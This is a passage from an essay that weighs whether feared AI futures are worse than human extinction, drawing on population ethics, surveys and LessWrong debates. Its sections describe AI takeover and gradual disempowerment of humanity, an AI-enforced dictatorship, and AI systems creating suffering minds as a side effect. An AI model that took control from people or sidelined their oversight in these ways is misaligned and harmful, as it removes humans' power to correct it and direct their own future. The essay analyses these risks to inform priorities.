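A simpler way to avoid the conclusion is to deny premise 4 and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Many people find this repugnant, but our sense that no number could be enough may be weak evidence, because nobody can picture the difference between a trillion lives and a trillion trillion. Accepting it also lets us keep adding up good and bad in the ordinary way. Of the available responses, this one seems to require giving up the least, though Mogensen takes no side on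 it.

One can also reject premise 5 by holding that the best lives have a kind of value that slightly bad lives can't cancel. Mogensen describes a theory that scores each life with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and another for trivial ones. In its simplest version, the second number matters only when the first numbers are tied. A life at (1, 0) together with a million lives at (0, −1) adds up to (1, −1,000,000), which still ranks above (0, 0). The theory avoids Mogensen's conclusion, but it implies that one deeply meaningful life could justify creating any number of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing.

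Mogensen doesn't say we should accept the conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, and he suggests two ways to soften this implication. We could reserve the word "tortured" for lives so dreadful that perhaps nobody will ever live one. Or we could say that the argument only ranks outcomes, and that we may have other strong reasons to preserve humanity.

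The argument is also about whole lives. An hour of cluster headache may be far worse than unconsciousness, but most people who have such attacks don't have tortured lives in Mogensen's sense. To apply his conclusion to a feared future, someone would have to show that at least one person's entire life there would fall below the threshold.

### How bad people think extinction is

Most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 579 people in two American samples and one Chinese sample about humanity going extinct within the next hundred years. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, fewer than 10 per cent called it good, and the rest said it was neither. Respondents most strongly endorsed three reasons for calling it bad: the loss of all human progress, a duty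 to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment in which the catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. They asked 257 British participants to rank no catastrophe, the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. Only 23 per cent chose the second, as Parfit did.

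The answers changed a good deal when the researchers described the future to other groups. Reminding people that survivors could go on to have a long future raised the share who agreed with Parfit to 50 per cent. Describing a very long future with no war, crime or sadness raised it to 77 per cent. A study of 855 Americans, again split between versions, found the same pattern, with 19, 39 and 67 per cent agreeing.

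So for many people, how bad extinction is depends on what it would prevent. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues also found that people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (*r* = 0.51). Some of these people would probably prefer extinction if the future were bad enough. But none of the versions described a bad future, so the study can't show how bad it would have to be.

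People also care about things other than wellbeing. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) found that people preferred a population of a million lasting 300,000 years to a population of a billion lasting 300 years, although the total number of people and their happiness were the same. If continuity matters in itself, a future would have to be worse than neutral by some margin before extinction was better.

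### How much happiness people want for the suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked more directly how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. In their first study, they split 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said that 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy before it would be better for the world to exist than not.

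The other group imagined that everyone in the world divided their time between the two feelings, and said that people would need to be happy 75 per cent of the time. The participants therefore treated a trade-off between people much like a trade-off within one life, which many philosophers refuse to do.

The second study, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with +1 and −1 as examples of very mild feelings. The people in the scenarios were "mildly" or "extremely" happy or unhappy. The last column of the table shows what share of people would have to be happy for a plain sum to equal zero if "mild" meant 1 and "extreme" meant 100.

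| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people required | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

Participants responded to intensity in the right direction, but far more weakly than they would have if they were adding up happiness and suffering. They would accept a world in which 18 per cent of people suffered extremely and the rest were barely happy, but reject one in which half the people were in bliss and the other half were slightly uncomfortable. Probably few would defend both answers if they saw them side by side, so we shouldn't use these percentages as precise estimates of *k*.

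People may give suffering extra weight partly because they believe it is more intense than happiness. To check this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the good and bad feelings were mild and equally intense. These participants still wanted about 62 per cent of people to be happy, or roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, so many gave suffering hardly any extra weight.

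### Do people accept the asymmetry?

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested whether ordinary people share the intuition philosophers rely on. Participants read about a couple with two children who couldn't decide whether to have a third. They judged whether various facts about the child were ethical reasons for having it, reasons against, or irrelevant. In two samples of 232 and 186 people, about 74 per cent said that an especially happy life was a reason for and an especially unhappy one a reason against. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent gave answers that fit the asymmetry.

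Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these results don't show what they seem to. A happy child would bring joy to the rest of the family. Learning that the child would be happy would also remove the couple's worries about illness, which makes it easier to say yes but isn't itself a reason to have a child. Participants had no way to indicate whether they saw the child's happiness as a reason or only as the removal of a worry. Aaron also notes that in two further studies, where people judged lives on a scale from 0 to 10, only about 47 per cent counted even the best life as a reason for having the child.

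Caviola's team avoided some of these problems by asking about worlds instead of parents. In one study, 369 people considered adding one person to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding a very happy person to the empty world got an average rating of 5.64, and adding a very unhappy one got 2.38. Both averages are about 1.6 points from the midpoint of 4, so happiness counted for about as much as suffering. Nobody else lives in the empty world, so the newcomer's effect on others can't explain the result.

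In the full world, the ratings were closer to the midpoint, at 4.74 and 3.14. If we take these ratings at face value, participants thought a new person mattered less when many others already existed, which conflicts with Mogensen's third premise.

The philosopher William MacAskill has cited the symmetry between these judgments. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that his summary is accurate for only one question in the research. The objection is fair, because when 789 people compared large and small civilisations, their preference for fewer unhappy people was stronger than their preference for more happy ones. At the largest sizes, they even preferred one billion happy people to ten billion.

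Changes in wording can produce very different answers. In one pilot, 101 people rated pressing a button on a magical machine that creates an adult. They rated creating a happy person at 4.4 out of 7, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one at 1.4, which looks like strong support for the asymmetry. In another pilot, people considered creating a new world that included ten people who generally suffered, and said how many generally happy people it would also need before they would press the button. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffered.

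Some of this difference may be justified, because someone who presses a button, unlike someone who merely evaluates a world, is responsible for the suffering that follows. Other differences are harder to justify. The researchers asked for the same number in two ways, and the median was 8.5 when they asked how many *times* more happy people there would have to be, but 3 or 4 when they asked for percentages.

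### What better data could settle

Better data on wellbeing could change whether the future with 10 billion people is judged worse than extinction. Suppose the people thought to be at −10 have adapted and are really at −4. The plain sum rises to +14 billion. If suffering counts four times, the total rises from −22 billion to 18 − 16 = +2 billion, so the future becomes better than extinction. It also becomes better than extinction if lives are worth starting only above +1, since the total is then 9 − 5 = +4 billion. But if creating happy people is neutral, the total is −4 billion and extinction is still better.

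The error could also go the other way, since people who are not in pain tend to underestimate it. If the worst lives are really at −20, even the plain sum falls below zero, to −2 billion.

Data can therefore settle a disagreement between two people who weigh lives the same way but predict different futures. Research on the relative intensity of pleasure and pain could also narrow some disputes that look moral. Caviola's participants gave pleasure and pain somewhat more equal weight when told that the two were equally intense.

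Measuring wellbeing can't settle whether suffering should count four times as much as happiness, or whether happy lives are worth starting. More surveys of moral opinion wouldn't settle either question, but they matter to arguments that rest on intuition. Aaron points out that several philosophers take the asymmetry for granted because it seems so intuitive. That is harder to justify when the intuition changes with the wording of the question.

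Someone who believes that nothing can outweigh a tortured life would agree that the facts matter. But to persuade them that a future with 10 billion people was better than extinction, we would have to show that not one of those lives was that bad. Evidence that outsiders exaggerate misery or that nearly everyone adapts wouldn't be enough.

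## Which feared AI futures the evidence covers

Step 4 of the argument was that people judge feared futures from outside, in the same way as they judge disability. Nobody has lived in one of these futures, so people certainly judge them from outside. But outsiders misjudged paralysis and dialysis because they forgot that patients still had other things to enjoy, and because they didn't foresee how well people cope with a condition that stays much the same. They are likely to make the same mistake only about a future where people would still have other things to enjoy and could cope because their conditions stayed much the same.

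Life in the futures that AI researchers and their critics fear ranges from fairly pleasant to about as bad as anyone can imagine.

### Comfortable lives without power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Humanity would lose any meaningful influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way of regaining it, though people might remain healthy and prosperous. This could happen without an initial disaster if people handed more and more decisions to AI systems, and their institutions came to depend on those systems until nobody could take the decisions back.

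In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator told it to. People would lose their economic value and then their political weight, and machines communicating with other machines would increasingly shape culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, and that in one of them AI systems come to run society without people challenging them.

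*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, describes more fully how people would live. It supposes that AI systems care about humanity slightly, much as we might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if preserving it took almost none of our resources. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of our using them, but a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no use for people, and so no reason to give them bad lives. It could give humanity a tiny share of the available matter and energy and make life there as good as possible. People would lose the rest of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies, and the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge.

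One reader objected that this balance is fragile, because AI systems that valued people a little less than some other use of the same resources would let them die out. This objection is a reason to fear extinction, but it doesn't suggest that survivors would be miserable.

Research on people living in conditions that others dread is most useful for judging a future in which people survive but lose influence over humanity's long-term direction. Nearly everyone alive today already has almost no such influence, and few find life unbearable for that reason. Someone who can move only his eyes has lost far more control over his daily life than people in that future would lose, and he may still value his life.

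A lack of purpose might trouble them more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living, in which people are safe and comfortable but AI does everything worthwhile better than they can. The closest evidence is about unemployment, which lowers people's satisfaction with life for years but seems to affect their moods less. Some of an unemployed German's dissatisfaction may come from living among people with jobs, which would not happen in this future. But he can also hope to find work, and nobody in this future could. Even so, the drop in satisfaction after losing a job would leave most people well above any plausible neutral point.

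Hardly anyone thinks these lives would be worse than death, and an outsider who did would probably be making the mistake that Schkade and Kahneman described, judging a whole life by the one thing that is different about it. People who fear disempowerment mostly object to what humanity would forfeit, or think it wrong for people to lose control of their own affairs, and they could still object if everyone were happy. The evidence from disability is strongest for this future, but this is also where there is the least pessimism about wellbeing to correct.

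### A dictatorship that AI keeps in power

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A world that fits this definition isn't necessarily worse than extinction, because that would require its value to be below zero.

According to the EA Forum's page on dystopias, Ord classifies them by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, a few people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts the best-known enforced dystopia, and the page suggests North Korea as a real example.

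Past dictators needed workers to feed them and soldiers to protect them, and had to worry about what both groups thought. According to Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), a ruler with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need neither group and could put down any revolt without relying on anybody's loyalty.

Herd thinks that having a superintelligence might make a ruler kinder, though most people would find such power alarming. He argues that past rulers mostly hurt people because they were greedy, frightened or badly informed. Russian nobles exploited their serfs most when facing financial ruin. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that production suffered badly in later years. A ruler with a superintelligence would be rich, safe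 and well advised, and could make all his subjects wealthier than kings at almost no cost to himself. Herd imagines that they might have to celebrate "Samday" every week in his honour, perhaps for a thousand years. He expects most people who held such power to become better over time, but thinks a truly sadistic ruler would produce a horrible future.

Herd says he learned about the serfs only by asking AI models, so his history deserves some caution. His argument does give a reason to expect less cruelty for profit. But a reader replied that people who hurt others whenever they gain from it are not good people with bad incentives, and might go on hurting them for much smaller rewards, such as a moment's amusement. In a debate before Herd wrote his article, a LessWrong user called cousin_it pointed out that King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the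 same time, and attributed the difference to how much power Leopold had over each group. Neither Herd nor cousin_it can cite a ruler who needed nobody, because there has never been one.

How well the evidence covers this future depends on how the ruler would govern. Under the ruler Herd describes, most people would live much as they would in the comfortable future, apart from a compulsory festival, and outsiders would probably overestimate how bad it was. Under a ruler who governed like North Korea's, the best evidence would be testimony from people who have lived under such regimes. That testimony is much less positive than the surveys of locked-in patients, and much less representative.

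### Suffering that someone intends

Most writers who expect AI to cause vast suffering think the suffering would be a side effect. But Althaus and Gloor, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, also mention threats. If two factions compete and only one cares about suffering, the other can threaten to cause a great deal of it unless it gets its way. The threatener loses little if the compassionate side gives in. If that side refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. Advanced AI would make such threats more dangerous if it let someone create as many victims as they liked.

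Almost everything we know about adaptation comes from misfortunes that nobody designed, such as strokes and paralysis. These don't get worse because the patient has learned to live with them, whereas a torturer who notices that a victim is coping can try something else. How far outsiders misjudge life with paralysis is therefore a poor guide to how far they would misjudge suffering that someone keeps adjusting to make it worse.

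Threats are slightly different, because a threat only has to frighten its recipient. If the compassionate side underestimated how good life with a disability can be, as outsiders usually do, someone could extort a lot from it by threatening to create people with locked-in syndrome, many of whom might have good lives. A better-informed side would not be frightened by this, so the threatener would have to choose something that really was terrible for the victims. Research on wellbeing would help both sides identify it.

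The closest evidence on a future of deliberately inflicted suffering comes from studies of severe pain and torture, in which people who weren't in pain tended to underestimate it. This gives some reason to think that outsiders underestimate how bad such a future would be, and no reason to think that they overestimate it.

### Artificial minds that suffer

Althaus and Gloor also describe how an AI system could cause enormous suffering without intending to. A system that didn't care about suffering might build fleets of robot workers, or supercomputers that simulate Earth's history for science. If minds that suffer were even slightly useful for these projects, it would create them. Althaus and Gloor compare this to evolution, which has produced vast numbers of suffering animals without aiming at anything. They admit that the same projects might create happy minds too. *The AI Risk Spectrum*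 gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour in terrible conditions.

These descriptions contain very little about what such a life would be like. We can picture a human slave's day in some detail, but "terrible conditions" for a program might mean boredom, pain, frustration at failing a task or something we have no word for. The descriptions also apply only if programs can have experiences, and some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can.

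In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues compared four futures that differ in whether AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judged the worst to be the one in which AI systems are conscious but society doesn't believe it, because people could then unknowingly cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. The next worst was the one in which society wrongly believes AI systems are conscious, because it might then neglect people and animals to benefit machines that feel nothing. Fernandez and colleagues thought the AI systems of 2024 were probably not conscious, but that nobody had a reliable way to tell.

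Outsiders who judge artificial minds may be wrong about whether an AI system is conscious at all, a mistake that outsiders in the disability studies could not make. The people who answered Bruno's questionnaire were obviously conscious, and the only doubt was about how well their lives were going.

Asking the system how it feels doesn't help much. A language model learns to talk about feelings from text people wrote, and its developer then trains it to describe itself in a particular way. Different training could lead the same model to describe itself as content, in agony or without feelings. Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested a way to make such answers more reliable in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). Developers could train a model on questions about itself whose answers they can check, then see whether it becomes reliable on other questions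 about itself.

Researchers have made some progress on questions whose answers they can check. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic planted the pattern for a particular idea in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model he tested detected and named the idea about a fifth of the time. So what a model says about itself can, at least occasionally, depend on what is happening inside it. But noticing an idea is very different from being in pain, and when a model reports pain, researchers have no known answer to compare the report with. As of late 2026, they have no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI systems.

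This leaves no artificial residents whose testimony could show that outsiders are too pessimistic or too optimistic. Artificial minds also may not adapt as people do. People get used to many hardships because of how their brains evolved. A designer might leave that ability out of an artificial mind, perhaps because a worker that is always bothered by its mistakes is more careful, but might just as easily leave out the ability to suffer.

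### Differences from the conditions studied

The table compares the four futures with what helped people in the studies to live well, or at least allowed their lives to end.

| | Comfortable but powerless | Dictatorship | Intended suffering | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can they die or leave? | They can probably die | If the ruler lets them | If the tormentor lets them | If whoever runs them lets them |
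| Does anyone gain by preventing adaptation? | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Do they have care and company? | Probably | Some would | Little or none | Unknown |

All four could be permanent, but permanence matters less to each person than it may seem. Even if a regime lasts ten thousand years, each of its subjects lives under it for at most one lifetime. Its length adds more lives without making each one longer or more painful. Permanence does take away hope, including hope for one's children, and the example of Frederick Douglass suggests that this could be very serious. Most of the subjects, though, would have grown up under the regime. Unlike someone paralysed at thirty, they wouldn't have lost something they once had, and they might not miss a freedom they had never known. It is also uncertain whether a regime could last that long. Herd thinks that even an all-powerful ruler would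 probably change his mind over the centuries, if only out of boredom.

Death is different because AI might change how long each life lasts. The locked-in patients in the surveys could expect to die within a few decades, and many refused resuscitation. A government with a superintelligence might be able to cure any disease and stop ageing. In Herd's future that would benefit people, but a cruel ruler could use the same medicine to keep someone alive who had every reason to want to die, and that person might suffer for centuries.

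Surveys of locked-in patients also leave out those who died early, and the unhappiest may have been more likely to die. In a future where nobody could die, these people would still be alive, so the average life would be worse than the surveys suggest, even if each person coped as well as a similar patient does today.

Whether rulers would interfere with adaptation depends on what they want. A dictator who fears revolt has a reason to let people settle into a routine, since contented subjects are less likely to rebel. He may also have a reason to keep them off balance by breaking up friendships, changing the rules and punishing people at random, so that nobody trusts others enough to organise. With AI he could do this to each person separately, with little effort. A dictator who had nothing to fear would have neither reason, and whether he let his subjects adapt would depend on his character.

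The dictator would also decide whether people had any company. If he left families alone, people would keep one of the main things that seemed to help the locked-in patients. North Korea punishes some people's relatives for their offences, so even a loving family can be a source of fear there. An artificial mind might have no family and no contact with anyone, like the uploaded woman in *Black Mirror*, or it might have a million copies of itself to talk to.

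### Minds altered to be content

A ruler with sufficiently advanced technology could change people's minds so that they were happy to serve him, instead of waiting for them to adapt. Herd lists "mind control for adulation" among the risks of putting one person in charge of a superintelligence, though he doubts that many rulers would want it, because forced praise is less enjoyable.

The ruler could turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one overnight, and in every later survey people would say they loved it. If residents' reports were our only evidence, we would have to count this as a great success. The locked-in patients' reports are good evidence partly because nobody set out to produce favorable reports. Those patients came to terms with their condition through their own efforts and with help from people who mostly wanted them to be well.

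If the ruler changes only what people say, they might be in agony while they praise him, and their reports would be worthless as evidence of how they feel. If he changes how they feel, they really are happy, and theories of wellbeing differ on how good their lives are, as they do for the contented slave. But these lives would be even harder to call worse than death, because the change may have removed most of what could make them actively bad.

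The alteration might also be so thorough that the original person no longer exists. If you took a woman who loved argument, despised flattery and wanted to be a judge, and turned her into a cheerful servant who cared about none of it, her friends might reasonably say she was gone. The change would then be closer to killing her and creating someone else. Whether it was good to create the servant depends on whether that life was worth starting, and the servant's satisfaction with going on living doesn't fully answer that.

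Altered minds therefore weaken the argument from outsiders' mistakes. An outsider who dreads this future may well be wrong about how it feels, as the argument claims, but she may have understood that everyone would be happy and objected to how they became happy.

### An argument about servitude

In February 2026 readers of LessWrong argued about one of these futures without agreeing on what it would contain. The argument began with a working paper by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked how soon people who are alive now should want someone to launch a superintelligence. He assumed that they have about 40 years left on average, and that they would live for about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, the launch increases their life expectancy when

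(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom allows for changes in the quality of life by multiplying the years by a weight, but the weight is always positive, which excludes the possibility that people survive and wish they hadn't. He also leaves digital minds with moral status for later, as one of several "arcane" considerations.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cousin_it objected that Bostrom had neglected outcomes much worse than everyone dying, such as "inescapable servitude" for large numbers of people. He thought such servitude would be typical of futures in which developers almost succeed in making AI safe. The AI would obey the powerful, who would use it to dominate everyone else forever. He thought they would do this because they enjoyed being dominant, including having people wait on them, rather than for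 money.

Another reader thought that powerful people were mostly selfish but would happily help everyone else if it was cheap. He imagined the head of an AI company as a "God-Emperor" who gave everybody eternal life in luxury and had them brainwashed into thanking him for it. He called this "not ideal" but much better than the present world, with its death and suffering. He asked cousin_it what the rulers would actually do to people, and whether they would kill them, torture them or make them work as waiters.

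In reply, cousin_it suggested that rulers might make people act out a war, breed them selectively, sell them to one another or alter their minds until they behaved like the house-elves in *Harry Potter*. He was sure that a world in which some people had total power over others would be dark, but he said he wasn't "envisioning something specific that's dark".

One other participant observed that people with unlimited powers in the video game *Minecraft* don't usually torture the villagers, and another admitted doing so. A third pointed out that fates worse than death already occur every day, and that anyone with the medical powers described in Bostrom's paper could inflict far worse ones.

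Several of the futures suggested in this exchange would need different evidence. If rulers made people work as waiters and otherwise left them alone, most would probably have lives worth continuing, and an outsider who found the idea unbearable would be making the common mistake of underestimating a life unlike their own. Studies of disability provide very little evidence about people whose owners breed them and sell their children, for whom the testimony of former slaves is much more relevant. House-elves, the willing servants in Harry Potter, would report that they were delighted, but whether their lives were good would still depend on what makes a life good, which is disputed.

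In Bostrom's formula, the result depends heavily on the value given to a year of servitude. Suppose that launching a superintelligence brings a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, a 40 per cent chance of 1,400 good years and a 50 per cent chance of 1,400 years of servitude, and that a good year is worth 1. If a year of servitude is worth 0.5, the launch is worth 560 + 350 = 910 good years on average, compared with 40 for never launching. If a year of servitude is worth −1, the launch is worth 560 − 700 = −140. The two options are equal when a year of servitude is worth about −0.74. The waiters would probably be above that value, and people whose owners sold their children might well be below it.

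## What the doubt implies for choosing between extinction and suffering risks

Step 5 of the argument from outsiders' mistakes was that we should discount judgments that a future would be worse than extinction, and therefore give suffering risks lower priority. How much the discount matters depends on how bad the future would be if the judgment were right. A small model with illustrative numbers shows why.

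Set extinction at 0, and suppose someone judges that a particular future would be worse. Let *r* be the chance that they are right. If they are right, the future is worth −*b*, and if they are wrong, it is worth +*g*. On average it is worth

−*rb* + (1 − *r*)*g*

which equals zero when

*r* = *g*/(*b* + *g*)

| Value if the judgment is right | Value if it is wrong | The future is better than extinction if *r* is below |
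|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | +0.1 | 67% |
| −1 | +0.1 | 9% |
| −10 | +0.1 | 1% |

The first row could describe a drab dictatorship that leaves people's private lives mostly alone. Someone could think the judgment was 60 per cent likely to be right (*r*) and still prefer that future to extinction. The second row could describe mass torture, and to prefer that future they would have to be more than 91 per cent sure that the judgment was wrong. The evidence that outsiders are too gloomy is strongest for lives like those in the first row, so it can reverse the choice between extinction and a mildly bad future but hardly affects the choice when the future is extreme.

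Research on disability bears on only part of *r*, because the rest depends on whether happiness can outweigh suffering.

### When doubt changes priorities

In the earlier invented example, survival brought a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny. Preventing extinction took priority when the tyranny was valued at +2 instead of −90. But the example considered only two cases, being sure the outsiders were right and being sure they were wrong.

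If there is a chance *r* that the outsiders are right, the tyranny is worth 2 − 92*r* on average. Survival is then worth 9.2 − 9.2*r*, and turning the tyranny into a good future would gain 8 + 92*r*. When *r* is 50 per cent, survival is worth 4.6 and improving the tyranny gains 54. The two values are equal when *r* is about 1.2 per cent. So if both goals are equally easy to achieve, preventing extinction takes priority only if we are almost certain that the outsiders are wrong.

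Now suppose the tyranny would be worth −1 if the outsiders were right. Survival is then worth about 9 whatever *r* is, and turning the tyranny into a good future would gain between 8 and 11. The choice between working on survival and working on improving the tyranny depends mostly on which is easier, and a better estimate of *r* would hardly help.

### Errors in the other direction

The model leaves out the possibility that a future is worse than outsiders think, although people who aren't in pain tend to underestimate pain. A small chance that outsiders have badly underestimated the misery in a future can cancel a large chance that they have overestimated it. Suppose outsiders judge a future to be worth −0.05, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they are right and a 70 per cent chance that it is really worth +0.1. It is then worth +0.055 on average. If 5 of those 70 percentage points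 go instead to the possibility that it is worth −1, the average falls to zero.

People may overrate good futures too. If they exaggerate good and bad futures by the same factor, correcting for this doesn't change the sign of survival's expected value. In the original example, halving both values still gives 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 45 = 0. Correcting outsiders' mistakes favours survival only if they exaggerate the bad futures more than the good ones, or set the neutral point too high.

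Someone who dislikes risk needs more reassurance. On a theory of risk developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, it can be rational to give the chance of avoiding the worst outcome less than its full weight, for example by squaring it. The future is then worth

−*b* + (1 − *r*)²(*b* + *g*)

and the limits in the first two rows of the table fall from 67 to 42 per cent and from 9 to just under 5 per cent.

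### Whether survival is good on average

Preventing extinction makes all survivable futures more likely, so its value depends on how good they are on average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried to work out whether that average is above zero.

They thought it was a mistake to add up the welfare of today's people and animals and project it forward, because our descendants will have much more power to shape the world. They expected those descendants to want, on average, roughly what people today would want after careful thought. Most of what people want for others is good, so a powerful civilisation should produce more good than bad.

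Critics with suffering-focused views can accept that forecast and still reject the conclusion, while others doubt the forecast itself. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the harm people did to animals would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. Mogensen points out that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for artificial minds, which we might also regard mainly as tools.

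It may also be easier to create something terrible than something wonderful. Many people think the best lives need freedom, real relationships and a sense of purpose together, while agony alone is enough to make a life awful. But this doesn't show that a careless civilisation would produce more bad than good, since most of what it made might have no feelings. A civilisation trying to create good lives could also create far more of them than a careless one would create bad lives by accident.

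According to a Sentience Institute essay, giving priority to preventing extinction depends on assuming that human survival has a highly positive expected value. If the expected value were only just above zero, preventing extinction would be good but not especially important.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive is about as important as making sure we survive. He treats the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance that humanity avoids losing nearly everything of value this century. *F* is the average value of the future if it does, as a share of the best we could feasibly reach.

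Suppose *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, which is close to MacAskill's view. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Raising *F* to its maximum would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

This reasoning needs *F* to be positive, because if *F* is negative, raising *S* makes things worse. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the model in more detail, assumes that *F* is positive. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), one reader expected future people to be so different from us that the future should count as neutral on average. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays in the series with MacAskill, replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures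 to keep the argument focused, and did not think such futures very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is correct, MacAskill gives bad things such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. With weights like these, even a small chance of a terrible future can make *F* negative. This could happen, for example, if nearly all survivable futures were worth 16 per cent of the best one, but a few contained as much suffering as the best one contains happiness.

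| Weight on suffering | Survival is good on average if the chance of a terrible future is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% |

Doubting the judgment raises these limits, but the choice of weight changes them more. If the terrible future has only a 50 per cent chance of being as bad as it looks, and would otherwise be worth 0, the last two limits roughly double, to 7.4 and 3.1 per cent.

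MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

### Which worlds need saving

A world that comes close to extinction is probably badly run in other ways, so the future we would save by preventing extinction may be worse than average. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, *F* is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent, while in the badly run one they are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the badly run world. The future we saved is then worth 1.9 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent across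 both worlds.

A small change to the example makes the result more worrying. Suppose the badly run world is worth −1 per cent instead of +1. The average across both worlds is still 9 per cent, but the average value of a future we save is

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 19 = 0

So preventing extinction could be worth nothing on average even if the future looked fairly good overall. On the other side, Forethought acknowledges that if AI turns out to need much less computing power than we think, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but a good future could also contain more value.

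If humanity died out, another civilisation might take its place. Forethought thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If there were a 50 per cent chance of a successor that did as well or as badly as we would have done, extinction would have half the expected value of survival. That would halve the stakes but not change whether survival was better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the possibility of successors strengthens the case for preventing extinction, since another civilisation may care less about the things we value.

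### The argument in 2026

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) asked why people who care about the very distant future now worry so much about small groups seizing power. Preventing extinction seemed to her one of the few actions that could still make a difference in a trillion years, whereas the effects of most actions fade within decades or centuries. She accepted that AI might change this, for instance by letting a dictator live forever.

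MacAskill replied under her article that AI safety is mostly not about extinction, if extinction means that no civilisation from Earth ever spreads to the stars. He put the chance that something happens by 2100 to prevent that spread at under 1 per cent, but he thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that something this century would meaningfully affect how good that civilisation's long-term future is. He thought humans would probably still exist in 2100 even if AI systems took control from them, because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

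Other readers were less confident. One asked whether MacAskill's figure allowed for mirror life, which means artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules. These might spread because existing immune systems could not recognise them. Another thought human extinction was the most likely result of losing control to AI. But if MacAskill is right, most work on AI safety affects which survivable future we get, so it shouldn't count only as work against extinction.

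Hutchinson ended up giving somewhat more priority than before to risks that wouldn't kill everyone, though she worried that she was partly following the opinions around her.

### Can anyone reduce suffering risks?

Forethought estimates that failing to flourish is a problem roughly 100 times the scale of failing to survive. It guesses that the problem is also 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so these roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable in value, which is sensible given how rough the figures are. It makes no separate estimate for s-risks.

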